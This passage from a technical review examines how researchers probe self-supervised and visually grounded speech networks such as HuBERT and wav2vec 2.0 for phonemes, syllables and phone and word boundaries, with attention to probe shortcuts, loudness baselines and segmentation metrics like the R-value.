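Every answer is right, although nothing in the layer represents the phoneme /p/. The shortcut requires only that the hidden states for one sound also indicate the sound before it.

### Neighbouring phones in a single frame

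Hidden states also carry information about neighbouring phonemes. Belinkov and colleagues shifted their labels by up to three phonemes, so that the probe had to predict an earlier or later phoneme from the current frame. Accuracy fell only moderately for phonemes up to three places back, but dropped sharply even for the next one. The recurrent layers in these recognisers pass information only forwards in time, so the hidden state at each frame can draw on much more of the past than of the future.

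A Transformer can bring in information from both directions. Choi and colleagues examined how it does so in their 2026 study of phonetic context, using the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and a related network called WavLM. They took one frame from the middle of each phone and computed a direction for each phonetic feature. For voicing in the current phone, it is

v₀ = mean(r | current phone voiced) − mean(r | current phone voiceless)

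where r is the hidden state. Sorting the same frames by whether the *previous* phone is voiced gives v₋₁, and sorting them by the next phone gives v₊₁. If the network used one direction for all three, a frame could indicate that something nearby was voiced but not which phone. In fact the directions for different positions were nearly perpendicular, in English and in recordings from 95 other languages. The features also kept the same relations to each other at every position, with high opposed to low, for example. Each frame thus contains similar descriptions of several phones in separate subspaces.

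Phones are represented more weakly the further they are from the current one. Vectors for the immediate neighbours were shorter than those for the current phone, and vectors for phones two places away were shorter still. Analogies such as [b] ≈ [d] − [t] + [p] worked for the immediate neighbours but almost never for phones two places away, even though the directions for those phones were still measurable. Choi and colleagues suggest that the other information in a single frame obscures them.

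They also tracked these directions over time. Where a voiced phone followed a voiceless one, frames matched the direction for "next phone voiced" more strongly up to the boundary marked by TIMIT's annotators, and the direction for "current phone voiced" more strongly after it. The representation changes when the phone does, so the network does not simply mix in a fixed stretch of surrounding sound. This fits its training task, which is to fill in gaps of about 200 milliseconds from the sounds on either side.

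Separate subspaces are useful but risky for a phoneme probe, because they let a linear probe ignore the neighbouring phones but also let it use them as clues. In Martin and colleagues' experiment, "the previous phone is [s]" is the kind of property that a linear probe could read from a frame.

### Consonants that speakers leave out

English speakers often drop the last consonant of a cluster, saying "test" as "tes". Listeners can still recover the /t/, though it has no phone of its own, so these words offer another way to separate phonemes from sounds. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, studied the pattern in African American English, where it is common and contributes to recognition errors. They collected 6,760 words from 156 speakers in Washington, DC and Detroit, about half with the final consonant and half without.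 A forced aligner labeled each word by selecting either a full or a reduced pronunciation.

Probes with one hidden layer told the two kinds apart with about 70 to 80 per cent accuracy for speakers who were not in the training data. Mojarad and Tang then gave the probe only the first consonant, such as the [s] of "test", using its first quarter, half or three quarters, or all of it. Accuracy rose as they included more of the consonant. They conclude that the first consonant carries traces of whether the second consonant follows.

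The traces could be in the sound, because a speaker who is about to say [t] pronounces the [s] a little differently. They could also come from the attention layers, which had access to the whole utterance even though the probe was given no frames of the [t]. Choi and colleagues' results imply that the network's representation of a frame of [s] also contains information about the next phone. Cutting the recording off after the [s] before running the network would show how much of the evidence is acoustic.

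In a further experiment, Mojarad and Tang tested whether the missing consonant could still be identified from a reduced cluster. They trained a probe on the [n] of words that had lost the final consonant of /nt/ or /nd/, and tested it on words with the full cluster. It identified the cluster with a peak accuracy of 93.5 per cent in wav2vec 2.0 and 95 per cent in Whisper. They argue that the networks treat a reduced form as a variant of the full one. On this view, accuracy was lower in the first experiment because the difference between full and reduced forms is gradual.

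The results of both experiments could have other explanations. Aligners make mistakes in labelling whether a faint [t] is present, and these alone would lower accuracy in the first experiment. In the second, each word always has the same cluster, such as /nt/ in "want" and /nd/ in "hand". The researchers put different speakers in the training and test sets and limited each word to 100 examples, but the two sets could still share words. A probe could therefore recognise "want" from its context and predict /t/ without any trace of the /t/ in the [n]. Shuffling the labels lowered accuracy to between 46 and 53 per cent, which rules out some errors in the procedure but not this explanation. Testing on words absent from the training set would rule it out.

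### Does good discrimination require categories?

In *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories*, Schatz, Feldman and colleagues (2021) argue that a representation could pass every ABX test for a language without sorting speech into that language's phonemes, or even into its vowels and consonants. Their paper is about infants, who during their first year get better at distinguishing the sounds of their own language and worse at distinguishing many foreign ones. By 10 to 12 months, for example, American infants distinguish the [ɹ] of "rock" from the [l] of "lock" better than Japanese infants do. The standard explanation is that infants have learned the phonetic categories of their language.

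Schatz and colleagues simulated this learning with a much simpler model than HuBERT. It describes all the 10-millisecond frames in a training set as draws from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, without transcripts or boundaries. A new frame x is then represented by the probability that it came from each cluster k:

p_k = π_k N(x | μ_k, Σ_k) / Σⱼ π_j N(x | μ_j, Σ_j)

where π_k is the cluster's overall share of frames, and N is a Gaussian density with mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k. They trained separate models on English and Japanese and ran ABX tests on 1,295 pairs of sounds. For 81.7 per cent of the pairs, the model trained on the language in question made fewer errors. Japanese models had particular trouble with [ɹ] and [l], as Japanese infants do, and one hour of training speech was enough for this difference to appear.

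The clusters did not resemble vowels and consonants. There were more than ten times as many clusters as phonemes in the language, and each stayed the most probable for only about a quarter of a phoneme's duration. Schatz and colleagues also took the midpoint of the central sound in ten repetitions of a word. The ten midpoints fell into about two different clusters when one speaker said all the repetitions, and about three when there were ten speakers. A phoneme recogniser trained on transcripts assigned the ten repetitions to one category, so the recordings did not cause the split.

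The result applies to probes as well as to ABX tests. A probe learns from labels which small regions belong together, so it can assemble phonemes from pieces that the network never grouped. Schatz and colleagues anticipate the objection that the categories are then present implicitly. They answer that this would support the standard theory only if there were a plausible mechanism for reading the categories out and evidence that infants use it. We can apply the same standard to speech networks, because a probe's ability to read out phonemes does not show that later layers read them out too.

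Schatz and colleagues do not consider their case decisive, because they concentrated on one contrast and accept that someone may yet build a category-based model that learns from realistic speech. *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?* (Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues, 2021), by much the same group, develops this argument. It proposes that infants first learn a space in which useful differences are large, and divide it into categories later. It also separates three effects that researchers often treat as one. A sharp boundary when people label sounds is good evidence of categories. A peak in discrimination near the boundary shows at least that sounds form distinct clusters. Being better at some distinctions than others requires neither categories nor clusters, and it is the only one of the three effects with strong evidence in infants' first year. Children's labelling boundaries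 continue to steepen between the ages of three and seven.

Some evidence favours the view that infants form categories earlier. Feldman and colleagues themselves cite a study in which French infants' perception of voicing shifted between four and eight months in the direction that category learning predicts. People adopted in early infancy from Korea into Dutch-speaking surroundings later relearned a three-way Korean contrast faster than Dutch speakers with no exposure to Korean, and were better at extending it from one place of articulation to two others. This suggests that they had kept something more abstract than a memory of particular sounds.

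The question for speech networks is whether their hidden states have the properties that the Gaussian clusters lacked. They do better on duration. Choi and colleagues' feature directions changed at phone boundaries, and in a full sentence they often looked like a staircase with one step per phone. English, Kelleher and Carson-Berndsen, in *Discovering Phonetic Feature Event Patterns in Transformer Embeddings* (2023), found something similar in a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned for transcription. They trained probes for voicing, nasality and frication (the noisy airflow of sounds like [s]) on averages over whole phones, then applied them to single frames. The probes usually detected a feature throughout the phones that have it and in the frames just beside them.

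English and colleagues also note that separate probes for nasality and frication rarely detected both features in the same frame. In the ninth layer, this happened 12 times across the TIMIT test recordings, mostly where a nasal and a fricative were close together. But no phone in the training labels had both features, so accurate probes would rarely detect them together whether or not the network represents them as incompatible.

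All of these features are phonetic, so a staircase is evidence of phone-sized units rather than phonemes. It also provides little evidence about whether the boundaries between categories are sharp. Testing that requires sounds that change gradually from one category to another. *Sylber* (2024) describes such a test for self-supervised networks. The test creates intermediate steps between two rhyming words and checks whether the hidden states switch abruptly from one to the other. It leaves out vowels because human listeners perceive them less categorically than consonants.

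Another test is whether a network's categorization of a sound shifts with the surrounding sounds, as it may for human listeners. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema found such a shift for sounds between /l/ and /r/ in speech-trained versions of wav2vec 2.0. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (2026) examines the effect of neighbouring tones and concludes more cautiously that self-supervised training may not be enough for a network to combine some kinds of context with phonological categories. Training on explicit linguistic labels may still be necessary.

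## Testing for syllables

Syllables are harder to test for than phonemes because a language has many more of them and linguists disagree about where they begin and end. Loudness also rises and falls with each syllable, so the raw recording already shows roughly where most syllables are.

English has about 40 phonemes but thousands of syllables, most of them rare. In Khorrami and Räsänen's 93 minutes of recorded speech, only 113 syllables occurred at least 50 times. A syllable probe usually has to leave out the rarer syllables, so its score applies only to common ones.

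Syllable boundaries are uncertain because many consonants could belong to either of two neighbouring syllables. The [m] of "lemon" can close the first syllable or open the second. Vázquez Martínez (2026), in *findsylls*, derived English and Spanish boundaries by rule, and offers them as a consistent reference for comparing methods rather than as the true boundaries. Researchers usually accept any boundary within 50 milliseconds of the reference, which is a generous margin. If each syllable lasts 220 milliseconds, 100 of those milliseconds fall within the margin, so a boundary placed at random has about a 45 per cent chance of counting as correct.

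### The loudness baseline

Vowels are louder than most consonants, so a smoothed curve of a recording's energy, called its *envelope*, peaks near the centre of most syllables and dips near most boundaries. Vázquez Martínez ran a simple peak-finder on such curves for seven corpora of English, Spanish and Kono, a language of Sierra Leone. The best envelope found syllable centres with an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.93 for the best neural network. The envelope scored much lower on boundaries (0.61) and on whole syllables with both edges right (0.37). Two corpora of read speech supply 96 per cent of the syllables behind these averages, so the results are weak evidence about conversation.

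A claim that a network marks syllables needs an envelope baseline, scored with the same margin. Finding syllable centres is weak evidence of learning, and finding the edges is better evidence only to the extent that the network beats the baseline.

### Separating a syllable from its phones and its shape

Loudness is little help in identifying which syllable someone spoke, but a probe can identify the syllable even from a layer that represents only phones. The average of that layer's hidden states over "cat" is a mixture of [k], [æ] and [t], and a classifier can learn to recognise that mixture.

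One control is to compare syllables that contain the same phones in a different order, such as "ski" and "seek". If each hidden state described only the current phone, the average hidden state would be nearly the same for both syllables. But hidden states also carry information about neighbouring phones, so a probe could still separate the two words by detecting a [k] directly after an [s].

*Residualisation* is a stricter control. The researcher fits a regression that predicts each syllable's vector from its phones and their positions, subtracts the prediction, and probes the remainder. If the remainder still identifies the syllable in new recordings, the layer encodes something about the combination beyond the separate contributions of its phones. The same procedure should be applied to the acoustic input, because neighbouring sounds change each other's pronunciation and could leave a similar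 remainder in the audio itself.

A syllable's shape, such as consonant-vowel (CV) or consonant-vowel-consonant (CVC), is a third property. A probe for identity can rule out many candidates by shape alone, so the candidates should include several of each shape. A probe for shape can use the proportion of consonant as a shortcut, even on syllables absent from its training, because consonants usually contribute more to the average over a CVC syllable than over a CV syllable. "Ski" (CCV) and "seek" (CVC) are useful here too, because they have the same phones but differ in shape.

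### Phones, syllables and words in the same networks

Khorrami and Räsänen tested for phonemes, syllables and words in the same visually grounded models. Earlier studies had used different networks, measures and kinds of speech for different units, and few had reported an untrained baseline. Their motivation was the hypothesis that infants could acquire linguistic units as a by-product of learning to predict what they see from what they hear.

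They trained three speech encoders, each with 40 log mel values every 10 milliseconds as input:

- CNN0 has five convolutional layers and follows an earlier published design.
- CNN1 has six convolutional layers. Khorrami and Räsänen chose the stretch of sound that each layer covers to match the typical length of phones, then syllables, then words.
- The RNN has one convolutional layer and three recurrent layers. The last recurrent layer gives only one vector per utterance, so they analysed the layers below it.

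One set of models learned from 566,432 synthetic captions in eight voices, and another from almost 400,000 captions recorded by 2,683 people. The test speech consisted of 5,000 other synthetic captions and 6,253 utterances from the Brent corpus, in which caregivers talk to infants at home. All three encoders learned to match speech with pictures about equally well.

For the identity tests, Khorrami and Räsänen averaged each layer's activations over each phone, syllable and word. They dropped types with fewer than 50 examples and applied four measures: d-prime for single units, the purity of k-means clusters, a linear support vector machine, and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They scored the classifiers by class-averaged recall on utterances outside the training data. The table gives results for CNN1 on the synthetic captions.

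| | Phones | Syllables | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types tested | 47 | 232 | 168 |
| Recall by guessing | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Nearest neighbour, log mel input | below 40% | below 20% | below 20% |
| Nearest neighbour, best layer | about 80% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Same, model trained on recorded speech | about 70% | about 70% | about 70% |
| Cluster purity | nearly 0.30 (layer 4) | slightly below words | about 0.45 (layer 5) |

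Trained and untrained networks both improved on the log mel input, but trained networks improved far more. Cluster purity in the untrained networks showed no comparable rise in the deeper layers. Purity for phones was only 0.16 on the input. Scores on the Brent recordings were lower but followed the same pattern.

Single units were poor at separating types of any size. In every network, d-prime was highest, or close to highest, at the input, so a single mel band was on average as informative as a single hidden unit. The information evidently lies in patterns across many units, although d-prime can miss a few selective units.

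The nearest-neighbour classifier did clearly better than the linear one on phones, but the two differed little on syllables and words. Khorrami and Räsänen conclude that the networks encode phones differently depending on context. For example, the vectors for [æ] in "cat" and "man" might lie in separate regions, which a nearest-neighbour classifier can handle more easily than a linear one, because the linear one can only draw flat boundaries. A layer organised around whole syllables or words would produce this pattern.

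Syllables are hard to distinguish from words in English because many words have only one syllable. Khorrami and Räsänen acknowledge that this limits how well they can separate the two levels. After they dropped rare types, the Brent test set had 13,849 syllables and 13,218 words, so most of the syllable and word examples must be the same stretches of sound.

The tests also did not separate syllables from their phones. The 80 per cent accuracy for syllables does not require the network to represent the syllable as a unit. A probe that had to identify three phones independently, at 80 per cent accuracy each, would get all three right only 51 per cent of the time (0.8³), but the syllable classifier chose among 232 known combinations, so it could often identify the syllable even when one phone was doubtful.

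Syllables and words were easiest to classify from the middle layers of CNN0, the middle to next-to-last layers of CNN1, and the second recurrent layer of the RNN. Phone classification was often best in the same layers, although purity in CNN1 peaked one layer later for words than for phones. These results are less orderly than the summary in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (Räsänen, 2026), which describes the study as finding phones in early layers, syllables in the middle and words deeper down.

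### Boundaries in the same networks

Khorrami and Räsänen also tested whether activations change at the boundaries of linguistic units. They reduced each layer's activations to a single curve over time and compared its peaks with the annotated boundaries. They tried three curves: the rate of change in the length of the activation vector, the rate of change in how evenly activity was spread over the layer's units, and the output of a linear regression trained to be high at boundaries. The regression worked somewhat better than the other two.

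On synthetic speech, CNN1 and the RNN had the best F1 for syllables, 0.64, and CNN0 had 0.63. The best F1 for phones was 0.66, with a margin of 20 milliseconds instead of the 50 used for syllables. Early convolutional layers were slightly better for phones, and deeper ones for syllables and words.

Untrained networks did nearly as well as trained ones, and the gap was even smaller on the Brent recordings. The absolute scores are also inflated, because the researchers fitted the regression on part of the test data, chose the best detection threshold on the same data, and counted the start and end of every utterance as correctly found. This helped trained and untrained networks alike, so the comparison between them is still informative. Learning from pictures greatly improved how well the networks encoded which syllable was spoken, but hardly improved how well they marked where it began.

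The study has no separate envelope baseline. The log mel input is a partial substitute, since its values are energies and a regression can use them to pick out quiet frames. The convolutional networks did better than the log mel input on syllable boundaries, but networks with random weights also achieved much of that gain.

### Blocks in a visually grounded HuBERT

Peng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Syllable Discovery and Cross-Lingual Generalization in a Visually Grounded, Self-Supervised Speech Model*, found clearer boundaries in VG-HuBERT, a version of HuBERT with further training on matching spoken captions to pictures. They looked at how similar the frames of an utterance are to each other. If C is the matrix of hidden states, with one row per frame, then

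S = C Cᵀ

contains the dot product of every pair of frames. In VG-HuBERT, S has bright square blocks along its diagonal, each about one syllable long. Frames within a syllable are alike and differ from those next door. In the original HuBERT such blocks are barely visible.

A *minimum cut* algorithm turns the blocks into boundaries. It divides the frames V into consecutive segments A₁ to A_K so as to minimise

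Σₖ cut(Aₖ, V − Aₖ) / vol(Aₖ)

where cut is the total similarity between frames inside the segment and frames outside it, and vol is the total similarity between the segment's frames and all frames. Take four frames that form two syllables of two frames each, with a similarity of 1 within a syllable and 0.1 between syllables. Dividing them in the middle gives 0.4/4.4 + 0.4/4.4 = 0.18. Dividing them after the first frame gives 1.2/2.2 + 1.2/6.6 = 0.73, so the algorithm prefers the middle.

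The algorithm requires K as an input. Peng and colleagues set it from the length of the recording and an assumed syllable duration, deliberately made too many segments, and then merged neighbours with similar averages. They tuned the merging on labelled validation data. The procedure therefore uses some prior information about syllables, though it used the same information when they applied it to HuBERT.

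The table compares both networks with an oscillator model that follows the rhythm of loudness. The R-value scores predicted boundaries, penalising too many or too few. All the networks were trained only on English.

| Method | English F1 | English R-value | Estonian F1 | Estonian R-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Loudness oscillator | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
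| VG-HuBERT | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

These scores look less impressive next to the loudness baseline. VG-HuBERT's English F1 is 0.15 higher than HuBERT's but only about 0.03 higher than that of the loudness-based oscillator. Plain HuBERT did worse than the oscillator in both languages, and its English precision of 0.44 is about what random placement would achieve. VG-HuBERT's success on Estonian is also less surprising because syllables are linked to loudness in that language too. Still, VG-HuBERT beat the oscillator in both languages, so its blocks reflect more than this measure of loudness.

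Peng and colleagues tested for syllable identity by averaging the frames in each segment and grouping the averages into 4,096 clusters. They counted a syllable as discovered if some cluster matched it with an F1 above 0.5, and used only multisyllabic words so that recognizing a whole word would not count as recognizing a syllable. This gave 902 syllables for VG-HuBERT and 522 for HuBERT. The test does not distinguish encoding a syllable from encoding its sequence of phones.

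HuBERT's boundary scores were similar at every layer, whereas VG-HuBERT's were best in the middle and later layers and peaked at the ninth, just below its best layer for word boundaries. Training HuBERT further on the same captions with its original objective brought no real improvement, so Peng and colleagues attributed VG-HuBERT's improvement to the pictures.

### Which training produces the blocks

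Later work showed that pictures are not necessary. SD-HuBERT (self-distilled HuBERT) learns from sound alone. *Self-Supervised Syllable Discovery Based on Speaker-Disentangled HuBERT* (Komatsu and Shinozaki, 2024) explains that in SD-HuBERT an extra token gathers information from the whole utterance, and one copy of the network learns to assign the utterance to the same category as a second copy does. The training objective includes neither syllables nor boundaries, yet similar blocks form in the middle layers.

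Komatsu and Shinozaki found that these categories mostly reflect the speaker's voice. Knowing an utterance's category removed 61 per cent of the uncertainty about who was speaking. They replaced the utterance-level objective with a frame-level one, in which a student network receives a recording with an altered voice and has to reproduce what a teacher network computes for each frame of the original. The results below are for LibriSpeech. Syllable purity is the average share of a cluster that belongs to its most common syllable.

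| Network | Boundary F1 | R-value | Syllable purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| VG-HuBERT | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| SD-HuBERT | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Frame targets from the teacher's last layer | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Frame targets from the teacher's sixth layer | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.10 |

The last two rows differ mainly in the layer that supplies the targets. HuBERT's second-round targets come from the sixth layer, which corresponds closely to phones, while the upper layers correspond better to words. Komatsu and Shinozaki conclude that syllables emerge when a network has to predict targets that are linguistically coarser than phones.

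Their own finding about SD-HuBERT does not fit this explanation well, because the model's training target is largely the speaker's voice. Perhaps the targets only have to change slowly over time, whether or not they are linguistic. Training a network to predict slowly changing, non-linguistic properties of the sound would help to test this.

### Syllables without further training

HuBERT may contain information about syllables even though its blocks are faint. In *SyllableLM*, Baade, Peng and Harwath (2024) looked for this information in the network's predictions instead of its hidden states. They slid a one-second mask along the recording and measured the probability that HuBERT gave to the correct label of each hidden frame. If hearing the start of a syllable makes the rest of it much easier to predict, these probabilities also form blocks, which the minimum cut algorithm can divide.

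On LibriSpeech, this raised HuBERT's F1 from 0.47 to 0.60 without changing the network. The R-value rose only from 0.55 to 0.56 because the method produced too many boundaries. An unmodified HuBERT therefore contains usable evidence about syllable-sized units, but the boundaries are rough.

*ZeroSyl* (Visser, Malan and colleagues, 2026) also avoids further training. It takes syllable boundaries from the length of the hidden-state vectors in the intermediate layers of WavLM, a relative of HuBERT, and reports competitive scores. A loudness control is especially important for this method because vector length may rise and fall with loudness. Khorrami and Räsänen used vector length as one of their three curves, and untrained networks also did well in those tests.

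### Networks trained to form syllables

Other training methods impose segments directly. After finding rough boundaries in HuBERT's predictions, Baade and colleagues trained a copy of the network to minimise

L = (1/T) Σₜ | xₜ − m(t) |²

where xₜ is the new hidden state for frame t and m(t) is the average of the old hidden states over the segment that contains t. This pulls all the frames of a segment towards the same vector. Blocks in the similarity matrix are then what the training was designed to produce, and they are not evidence that syllables emerge unprompted.

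After two rounds, F1 reached 0.71 with HuBERT and 0.73 with another self-supervised network, data2vec 2.0. The initial boundaries mattered a great deal, because the training sharpens a division that is already roughly right. In a comparison on LibriSpeech's development set, F1 reached 0.70 when training started from HuBERT's predictions, but only 0.50 when it started from the faint blocks in HuBERT's hidden states.

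Researchers can also choose the size of the units. Baade and colleagues varied the number of segments per second, and the table shows how well the boundaries matched each kind of unit.

| Segments per second | Phone F1 | Syllable F1 | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.33 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 6.25 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 5.0 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 4.3 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

At 4.3 segments per second, the units matched words slightly better than they matched syllables. Their length can fairly be called "syllable-like", but these scores do not show that the units correspond more closely to syllables than to short words.

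*Sylber* uses a similar loss but takes its first segments from SD-HuBERT and trains the network to output zero during silence. The resulting blocks are clean enough to find in a single pass through the frames, by starting a new segment whenever a frame differs too much from the current segment. F1 on LibriSpeech was 0.72, and syllable purity was 0.64. Although Sylber was trained only on English audiobooks, its F1 was also 0.72 on English telephone conversations and on Spanish, and 0.71 on Mandarin.

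These scores seem to conflict with *Sylber 2.0* (2026), which introduces a successor intended for all languages. It states that earlier syllable tokens do not generalise to other languages and styles, and lose acoustic detail such as the speaker's identity. Both could be true, because finding boundaries in Mandarin may require little more than detecting rhythm, whereas a useful token also has to record which syllable was spoken.

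Vázquez Martínez's comparison gives these networks the loudness baseline that most of the original studies lacked. All figures are F1 scores.

| Method | Centres | Boundaries | Whole syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness envelope | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| VG-HuBERT, minimum cut | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Sylber, its own segmentation | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Sylber, peak-finding | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

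Sylber outperforms the loudness envelope most clearly in recovering whole syllables. In detecting boundaries, Sylber's own segmentation method beat the envelope by only 0.02. Applying the envelope's peak-finder to the same Sylber hidden states added another 0.07.

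## Testing for phone and word boundaries

Most probing studies take the boundaries of phones and words from an aligner. Others test whether the hidden states alone are enough to locate them. These studies either train a classifier on labelled boundaries or, without any training, look for places where adjacent hidden states differ sharply. The two methods can give very different results for the same network.

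### Labelling each frame

A researcher trains a boundary probe the same way as a phone probe, but labels each frame 1 if an annotated boundary falls inside it and 0 otherwise. The probe outputs pₜ, the probability that frame t contains a boundary. On held-out speech, the researcher marks a boundary wherever pₜ exceeds a threshold such as 0.5 and compares the marked times with the annotation.

The average phone in TIMIT lasts 82 milliseconds, so only about one 20-millisecond frame in four contains a phone boundary, and word boundaries are rarer still. A probe that never marks a phone boundary is therefore right about three quarters of the time. To counter this, researchers often give boundary frames a larger weight w in the loss:

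L = −Σₜ [ w yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ) ]

where yₜ is the label. For an ideal probe, this has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 1/(1 + w). With a weight of 3, the probe marks every frame that has at least a 25 per cent chance of containing a boundary. It finds more boundaries and raises more false alarms, but gains no information.

In *Phoneme Segmentation Using Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Strgar and Harwath (2022) trained such a classifier on frozen copies of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. They tried several weights and settled on 1, which means no weighting. Their probe is powerful because each decision can draw on 19 frames, or almost 0.4 seconds of speech, from all layers at once. It applies a nine-frame convolution to every layer, adds the results and passes them through five more convolutions. In *Analyzing Speech Condition Effects in Dysarthric ASR*, Muthu, Gupta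 and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe with a four-frame window on each layer of the speech recogniser Whisper. This design gives more direct evidence about what is easy to extract from a single layer.

### Looking for sudden changes

Pasad and colleagues designed a detector for word boundaries that needs no trained probe:

1. Normalise each dimension of the hidden states over the utterance, so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
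2. Compute the distance between each pair of adjacent frames, gₜ = d(f̂ₜ₊₁, f̂ₜ).
3. Smooth this curve with a moving average.
4. Mark a boundary at every peak whose prominence, meaning its height above the dips around it, exceeds a threshold.

The detector relies on hidden states changing little within a speech unit and a lot from one to the next. Researchers earlier applied the same idea to other signals. *Gate Activation Signal Analysis for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* looked for phone boundaries in the gates of recurrent networks, which control how much each hidden unit updates at each step. *Blind phoneme segmentation with temporal prediction errors* (2016) looked for them in the errors of a network that predicts the next frame of sound.

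### Precision, recall and the R-value

A predicted boundary usually counts as a hit if it lies within 20 milliseconds of a true one. Precision is the share of predicted boundaries that are hits, recall is the share of true boundaries that the detector finds, and F1 combines the two as before. Papers usually report these scores multiplied by 100.

Phone boundaries are so close together that guessing does well. In 2009, Räsänen, Laine and Altosaar, in *An Improved Speech Segmentation Quality Measure*, calculated that windows of 20 milliseconds on either side of every boundary cover 45 per cent of the audio in TIMIT. Adding boundaries at random raises recall, and F1 does little to discourage it. They therefore proposed the *R-value*, which uses the over-segmentation rate, OS:

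OS = recall/precision − 1

r₁ = √( (1 − recall)² + OS² )

r₂ = (recall − 1 − OS)/√2

R = 1 − (|r₁| + |r₂|)/2

OS is 0 if the detector predicts the right number of boundaries, and 0.5 if it predicts 50% too many. r₁ is the distance from perfect performance, where recall is 1 and OS is 0. r₂ is the distance from the line on which the detector raises no false alarms.

*Blind phoneme segmentation* shows why F1 alone is misleading. Evenly spaced boundary guesses on TIMIT had a precision of 57.5 and a recall of 91.0. Their F1 of 70.5 beat the 69.5 of an earlier statistical method, but their R-value was 46.9, compared with 73.7 for the statistical method. The paper gives the spacing as 5 milliseconds, but the scores imply about 104,000 guesses in 86 minutes of speech, or one every 50 milliseconds.

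Scores also depend on how hits are counted. If a detector marks three adjacent frames around a single true boundary, what Strgar and Harwath call *lenient* scoring counts all three as correct, while *strict* scoring counts only one. A single prediction can also fall near two true boundaries, because 22 per cent of the boundaries in TIMIT are less than 40 milliseconds from another. Räsänen and colleagues prevent it from counting for both by cutting off the overlapping windows around the boundaries at the midpoint. In Strgar and Harwath's experiments, lenient scoring added 3 to 4 points with hand-labelled training data and 5 to 7 without it, which is as large as many of the differences between published methods.

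### Phone boundaries

The table shows how much the result for one network depends on the detector. All scores are for TIMIT, with rules against double counting.

| Input | Detector | F1 | R-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Evenly spaced guesses | 70.5 | 46.9 |
| Log mel spectrogram | Peaks | 79.8 | 82.8 |
| HuBERT, layer 9 | Peaks | 62.3 | 68.1 |
| HuBERT, layer 9 | Hidden Markov model | 75.6 | 79.2 |
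| HuBERT, layer 9, and log mel | Hidden Markov model | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| HuBERT, all layers | Trained classifier | 93.4 | 94.3 |

The peak-detection and Markov-model results come from *A Simple HMM with Self-Supervised Representations for Phone Segmentation* (Yang and Tang, 2024). Peaks in HuBERT's hidden states were much worse at locating phone boundaries than peaks in the plain spectrogram, and their F1 was lower than that of evenly spaced guesses. Yang and Tang's explanation is that each hidden state includes information about neighbouring sounds, so adjacent states differ less sharply than adjacent slices of sound. Part of the gap may come from timing, because their spectrogram had a frame every 10 milliseconds and HuBERT has one every 20.

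Their hidden Markov model looks for stretches of similar frames instead of sudden changes. It assigns each frame xₜ to one of 50 learned centres c. One version minimises

Σₜ ½|xₜ − c₍ₜ₎|² + λ × (number of switches between centres)

where c₍ₜ₎ is the centre for frame t and λ is a penalty that discourages very short segments. The version in the table limits the number of segments instead. It raised HuBERT's F1 by 13 points without changing the hidden states, so the low peak score partly reflects the choice of detector. For wav2vec 2.0, the Markov model was slightly worse than peak detection. Yang and Tang suggest that its phones do not form compact clusters.

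The trained classifier's F1 of 93.4 shows that HuBERT's layers together hold enough information to place nearly all phone boundaries. It is weaker evidence that HuBERT learned to mark those boundaries, because the probe has millions of parameters and was trained on hand-labelled examples. An earlier recurrent detector that used neither HuBERT nor wav2vec 2.0 already scored 90.7 under the same strict rules, so self-supervised features added less than 3 points on TIMIT.

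Strgar and Harwath also trained their probe without hand labels. They took noisy labels from the detector in Kreuk, Keshet and Adi (2020), *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Phoneme Segmentation*. The detector is a small convolutional network that learns to spot changes in the spectrum. Its labels missed many boundaries, so a weight of 1.4 worked best. The HuBERT probe reached an F1 of 81.8, compared with 78.9 for its training labels. The probe evidently could not reproduce all the errors in those labels, probably because true boundaries are more alike in the hidden states than false ones.

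Muthu and colleagues trained linear probes on recordings of Mandarin speakers with dysarthria, a disorder that makes articulation imprecise, and got much lower scores. The best layer had an F1 of about 33 on the original recordings and 59 on clean synthetic versions of the same sentences, although the probes had not been trained on synthetic speech. The low score may reflect blurred boundaries in the speech, but also poor labels, which came from the Montreal Forced Aligner. Muthu and colleagues note that this tool is less reliable on dysarthric speech.

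### Peaks in a visually grounded network

Harwath and Glass (2019), in *Towards Visually Grounded Sub-Word Speech Unit Discovery*, found phone boundaries in a network trained to match 400,000 spoken captions with pictures. They noticed that activity in the second of its five convolutional layers rises and falls over time. To measure this, they computed the length of the activation vector at each frame n:

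e[n] = √( Σ_f A[n, f]² )

where A[n, f] is the output of filter f. They then compared the peaks of this curve with TIMIT's phone boundaries. Precision was 89.3, recall 71.2 and F1 79.2, which corresponds to an R-value of about 79. A 40-millisecond window around each peak contained parts of two phones in 76.5 per cent of cases and of three phones in another 5.3 per cent. The peaks thus mostly mark transitions between phones.

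Training on pictures may contribute little to this segmentation. Yang and Tang got an F1 of 79.8 from the spectrogram alone, and Khorrami and Räsänen found that untrained networks marked phone boundaries nearly as well as trained ones. Chrupała concludes in his survey that the segmentation comes largely from the network's dynamics, not from learning.

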